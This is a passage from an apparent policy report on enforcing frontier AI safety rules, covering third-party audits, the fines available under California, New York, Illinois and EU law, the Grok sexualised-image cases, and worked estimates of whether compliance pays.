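A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that information alone is not enough to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report on the wider project by the same researchers, describes a doubling of government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers blame the long process between an inspection and a penalty. An accurate AI audit could have just as little effect if no official acts on it.

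Brundage and colleagues say the Gujarat trial's question of who should pay the auditors is unsettled for AI. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy as possible payers, and recommend research before choosing. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a good reason to want the truth, but few insurers know how to price a catastrophe that has never happened. A levy with assigned auditors is closer to what worked in Gujarat and looks like the better candidate for a pilot.

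### Few auditors and no settled standard

Even with a well-designed payment system, audits need qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If ten developers each needed eight specialists for six months a year, the audits would take 40 staff-years annually, about as much as those two organisations could supply if they did nothing else.

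More people could come from academia and from larger accounting and security firms, though the firms would need help with the AI-specific work. Brundage and colleagues think there are enough people for wide coverage at the lower assurance levels. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a British government plan, describes similar shortages and lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's main challenges.

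Auditors also lack agreed standards. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper on turning AI assurance into a profession, describes current practice as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In late 2025 several evaluation groups formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard covers matters such as access, conflicts of interest and the right to publish. This standard helps readers judge an evaluation, but it doesn't define how safe a model should be. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which accountants have but AI auditors are still writing.

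Industry and civil society draw different conclusions from this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, sees outside assessments as useful in appropriate contexts and wants standards to develop alongside practice. It says assessors can check a company's conclusions using a different method, or add staff and expertise when the company is busy. Extra staff may improve a test, but they are not auditing the company if they work as an extension of its team. If developers decide how assessors are used, they may favour extra help over independent checks.

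In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because tests often fail to measure what their designers intended and people disagree about which risks matter. Both groups are right that a detailed standard written today would soon be out of date. This justifies revising standards often, but it is a weak reason to wait, because auditors can already check whether a company kept its promises.

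Experts were optimistic before any state required such audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, found that 62% to 87% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. The survey measured specialists' expectations of model audits, not whether audits have prevented harm, and it provides little evidence about yearly audits of a company.

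### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers worry that auditors will leak valuable information. An auditor may see model weights, training methods and unfixed weaknesses, and may then work for a competitor. Thieves could also target the auditor if its security is weaker than the developer's.

Other industries handle similar risks with controlled rooms, monitored computers and staff who may not work on rival projects. An audit team can also divide the material so that no one person sees everything. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried another approach with Anthropic and AISI that hides each side's sensitive material from the other during a test. So far it has worked only on small systems that customers do not use.

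Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors note down or copy, and require them to work on company premises. This protects secrets but makes the audit harder to check, because a second team can't review notes that the first wasn't allowed to take. A compromise would be to keep the working papers in a locked archive at the company, where a second auditor or a court could examine them. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

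The auditor also has secrets to protect, such as private test questions. A company that asks the auditor for confidentiality should therefore promise not to keep this material or train models on it.

### Compliance on paper

An audit can confirm that a company has followed all its own procedures without showing that the procedures work. Suppose one developer promises 500 hours of outside red-teaming before each release but manages only 450, so its auditor has to report a deviation. A competitor promises only "appropriate testing", spends 20 hours and passes. If customers compare only the audit results, the more careful company looks worse, which may lead it to make a vaguer promise the next year.

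The Illinois law is vulnerable to this problem because it requires a framework but sets no minimum strength for the safeguards in it. Brundage and colleagues note that existing AI regulations contain few substantive standards. The Illinois audit still checks more than whether documents exist, because the developer must comply with its framework and the auditor must assess the controls behind it. For example, an auditor who samples logs could discover that a promised review never took place.

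Auditors could make vague promises less attractive by reporting how specific each one is. They could also test the safeguards directly, as red teams do, and report the results even where the framework promised nothing precise. Legislators could set a few minimum requirements, such as outside red-teaming before the release of any model that passes a dangerous-capability threshold.

Auditors also need oversight. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created a board that inspects, and can punish, the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has no such body, so an auditor that approves a careless developer risks its reputation but not a licence.

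## Penalties, costs and whether compliance pays

A developer caught breaking a promise by an audit has little reason to change if keeping the promise would have cost more than breaking it. Which costs more depends on the penalties officials can impose, how likely they are to impose them and how much the safeguards cost.

### How well companies kept voluntary promises

The commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023 carried no penalty for breaking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had done since. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

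Much of what companies did is not public, so a low score may mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little. The study also found the commitments so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public.

A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an improvement that would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

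Semafor reports that Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy allows more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some now think that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

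The executive had a point, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole cost while a rival may build the same dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. Both points are reasons for a law that binds every developer.

The existing state laws would not have prevented the change. California and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that wants to drop its promise to pause can avoid the fine by openly rewriting the framework first. In Illinois, it only has to publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

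### Who can impose a fine

State attorneys general enforce the three American laws on frontier models. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

| Law | Who seeks or imposes the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
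| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a large developer can be liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, according to the copy of the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, lists much the same grounds for liability in Illinois. A company that operates in Illinois without filing its disclosure statement also faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

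Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computation used in training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computation cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million.

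The EU's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in turn. It can first demand documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding.

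The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

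Violating the Act's outright bans carries higher fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Steptoe's legal guide *EU AI Act Decoded*. Since December 2, 2026, these bans have covered AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### First steps by regulators

In March 2026, before the AI Office could fine anyone, one of its officials said that large developers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act requires. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that some smaller developers had been more forthcoming.

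The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

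The office has few people to read the answers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, about one for each company questioned, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The news service Agence Europe had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 staff. People outside the office can provide some of the missing information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint form, a secure channel for developers' employees and another for companies that build on their models.

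Fines may take a while. Christoph points out that the European Commission quickly opened cases against large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but fined none of them in the first year. He thinks the investigations still made companies take the law more seriously.

In February 2026, a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute is about whether OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for the model, which depended partly on how well the model could work without supervision (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model fell short of the relevant level, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped tests of autonomous work. It added that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before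 the release.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. The allegation alone doesn't establish a breach, but it shows a problem with fining companies under rules they write themselves. A company can use ambiguity in its own framework as a defence, so it benefits from vague drafting unless officials interpret unclear wording against it.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

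Regulators have done more about Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could use Grok to digitally undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced that count, put the total number of sexualised images at about 3 million, a figure The Jerusalem Post also cites.

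Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 over sexualised images made with Grok. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had introduced measures to stop Grok from creating intimate images of people, but kept the case open. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases it can ask a court to block a site, according to National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*. Several countries had moved to block Grok by then, so Ofcom's investigation was probably only one reason for X's quick response.

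On March 26, a Dutch court banned Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their explicit permission and barred X from offering the function while people could still misuse it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, which would reach its €10 million cap after 100 days. Cyprus Mail (2026) describes the order as one of the first court rulings on xAI's responsibility for such tools.

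IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. At that rate, 1,200 violations would cost $3 million, as much as the largest single fine in Illinois, and 10,000 would cost $25 million. A penalty that grows with the number of violations suits this kind of abuse better than a single capped fine.

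The European Commission was still investigating on December 3. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok under the Digital Services Act, but none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned the chatbot. She doubts that Europe needs new bans as much as it needs to enforce existing law. The delay supports her view because this case is unusually easy. The images were public, and sexual images of children are plainly illegal. In harder cases, such as a fake invoice, the victim rarely knows which model wrote it.

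Developers can also take action against users. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Such a lawsuit may deter people who can be identified, but it does not fix weak safeguards. Virginia's Attorney General claims that xAI deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users.

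### What compliance costs

Safety work can be cheap compared with the harm it prevents. Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. Hiring twenty more people at $300,000 each would have cost $6 million a year.

A frontier developer also has larger costs. The table compares two companies that have promised the same programme in their safety frameworks. One has yearly revenue of $500 million, about where the state laws' heavier duties begin, and the other has $20 billion. The price of the trial is what Active Site paid to test how much models help novices in a laboratory. The other figures are assumptions, including that the computing needed to run models costs 40% of revenue.

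| Yearly cost | $500 million revenue | $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty safety and legal staff at $300,000 | $6 million | $6 million |
| One trial with human participants | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Outside audit, four staff-years at $400,000 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Classifiers that add 1% to the computing bill | $2 million | $80 million |
| Total | $11.5 million | $89.5 million |

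The larger company's costs depend most on computation. Its classifiers would cost $1.9 billion a year instead of $80 million if they raised the cost of running its models by 23.7%, as the ones Anthropic tested in early 2025 did. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can therefore save a large developer far more than reducing paperwork would.

Delay can also be expensive. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it 30 days late would cost the larger company up to $164 million in revenue and the smaller one about $4 million. The loss is smaller if customers wait, and larger if they move to a competitor permanently.

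Honest users bear some of the cost when a safeguard blocks them. If a service wrongly refuses 50,000 requests a day and each refusal costs the user $1, users lose about $18 million a year. Most of that loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, so a company worried about fines may block more than is good for its users.

The law adds less to these costs when a developer already does the required work. Latham & Watkins expects that companies meeting the California and New York rules will need no significant new spending for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028. The price of those audits is harder to predict, but it could be high because there are few qualified auditors.

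### When a fine outweighs the savings

Consider a company that cares only about money and would face no consequence except a fine. It has a reason to comply only if:

chance of being fined × size of the fine > cost of complying

The chance of paying a fine is the chance that officials discover the breach, decide to pursue it and win. Suppose this is 20%. The table applies that figure to the two companies above, with a $3 million state fine and with the EU maximum.

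| | $500 million revenue | $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | $11.5 million | $89.5 million |
| Expected cost of a $3 million fine | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| EU maximum | $17 million | $600 million |
| Expected cost of the EU maximum | $3.4 million | $120 million |
| Chance needed for the EU maximum to outweigh compliance | 68% | 15% |

For the smaller company, 3% of revenue is $15 million. The EU's alternative limit of €15 million is higher, about $17 million at the exchange rate used by RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Both figures are maximums, so the Commission can impose a smaller fine.

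If the chance of being fined were 20%, only the larger company would save money by complying, and only under the EU rule. A single $3 million fine, even if it were certain, would be less than the cost of either company's whole programme. Illinois would have to impose the maximum fine for five separate violations to cancel out what the smaller company saved by not complying, and for 31 to cancel out the larger company's savings.

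The result changes for cheaper duties. If an incident report costs $100,000 to prepare, filing it saves the company money when the chance of a $3 million fine for not filing is above about 3%. For outside red-teaming that costs $2 million, the chance has to be above 67%. The state fines are therefore large enough to make companies file documents, but usually too small to make them pay for expensive safeguards.

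Raising the chance of detection increases the expected penalty, but not always enough to make compliance pay. If Illinois's yearly audits raised that chance from 10% to 60%, the expected cost of a $3 million fine would rise from $0.3 million to $1.8 million, which is still less than the red-teaming would cost.

The 3% rule may also be weaker in practice, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If it fined the larger company $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the company would still save money by not complying even if it were certain to be caught, because the fine would be less than the $89.5 million saved.

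A daily fine avoids some of these problems because the amount grows until the company complies. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner that would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day and create a permanent AI Safety Board. At the maximum rate, one violation would cost $3 million after 12 days and about $91 million after a year, slightly more than the larger company saved. A daily fine is less useful against a breach that is already over, such as a false statement made before a release.

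### Lawsuits, insurance and contracts

Real companies face other consequences that can be much larger than a fine. By August 2026, SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). That is more than 100 times the largest single fine in Illinois. However, the sum also covers privacy and patent disputes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it relates to Grok's images. SpaceX had already warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" mode could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage the company's reputation (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

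An advantage of liability is that the amount owed depends on the harm. But the Illinois Act gives victims no right to sue, so they must rely on other laws. Three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action over Grok's images in March. They could identify the product they blamed, but someone who loses money to a scam usually can't. The developer can also argue that the criminal is responsible. SpaceX's AI division takes this position when it calls for the prosecution of people who try to make illegal images.

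Liability is least effective at deterring the largest harms. Suppose a company with $200 million in assets releases a model that contributes to $1 billion of damage. Even if the victims win in court, they can collect at most $200 million, so the company has no financial reason to prevent the other $800 million in damage.

Compulsory insurance could give developers a financial reason to prevent misuse before anyone is hurt. If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, an insurer needs $5 million a year just to cover the expected claims. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.4%, it needs only $2 million. If the insurer took the $3 million difference off the premium, the discount would more than cover $2 million of red-teaming. This works only if the insurer can tell good safeguards from bad ones, which independent audits could help it do. Catastrophic misuse is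 so hard to price that an insurer might exclude it, or cover it and go bankrupt when it occurred.

Contracts can create a stronger incentive than fines, because a bank or hospital can refuse to buy from a developer that fails an audit. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $1 billion a year if it lost 5% of its revenue this way. Some customers want fewer safeguards, though, so a developer can lose business just as easily by being cautious. The Department of War, for example, tried to remove Anthropic's restrictions on military use.

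A reputation for permissiveness can also either help or hurt a company. Virginia alleges in its complaint that xAI marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. A company that markets itself this way may gain users through the same behaviour that would drive customers away from a more cautious competitor.

A regulator's power to remove a product may matter most. If a quarter of the larger company's revenue comes from Europe, an order to withdraw its model there could cost up to $5 billion a year, more than eight times the maximum fine. The Commission would probably use this power rarely, since withdrawal also hurts European customers. These pressures have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no customers, offices or assets in the country.

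### Do the rules favour large developers?

Critics of regulation often argue that fixed costs protect large companies from competition. In the example above, staff, testing and auditing cost each company $9.5 million. That is 1.9% of revenue for the smaller company but only about 0.05% for the larger one. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have to spend 19% of it.

The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws largely resolves this objection. Even if the start-up in this example trained a frontier model, it would have only the basic duties and could avoid most of the $9.5 million.

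A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million crosses the threshold and may take on almost $10 million in fixed costs the next year. A company might therefore delay a sale or avoid a merger to stay below the threshold. Legislators could make the increase in costs more gradual by phasing in the duties between, say, $300 million and $700 million in revenue, but companies at the lower end would then have to pay for some of them sooner.

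The criticism is stronger in the EU, where the duties for systemic risk depend on the model rather than the company's revenue. The limit on fines is also harsher for small developers. For the start-up with $50 million in revenue, €15 million is about a third of its annual revenue, while the larger company can be fined at most 3% of its own. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it may never fine a start-up close to that much, but investors can't be sure.

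Exempting small developers from all requirements would be a mistake, because a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. Governments could instead pay for some of the tests, or let several small companies share an evaluation team. If a shared team cut the start-up's fixed costs from $9.5 million to $3 million, the start-up would still spend 6% of its revenue on them, more than three times the share that the $500 million company pays.
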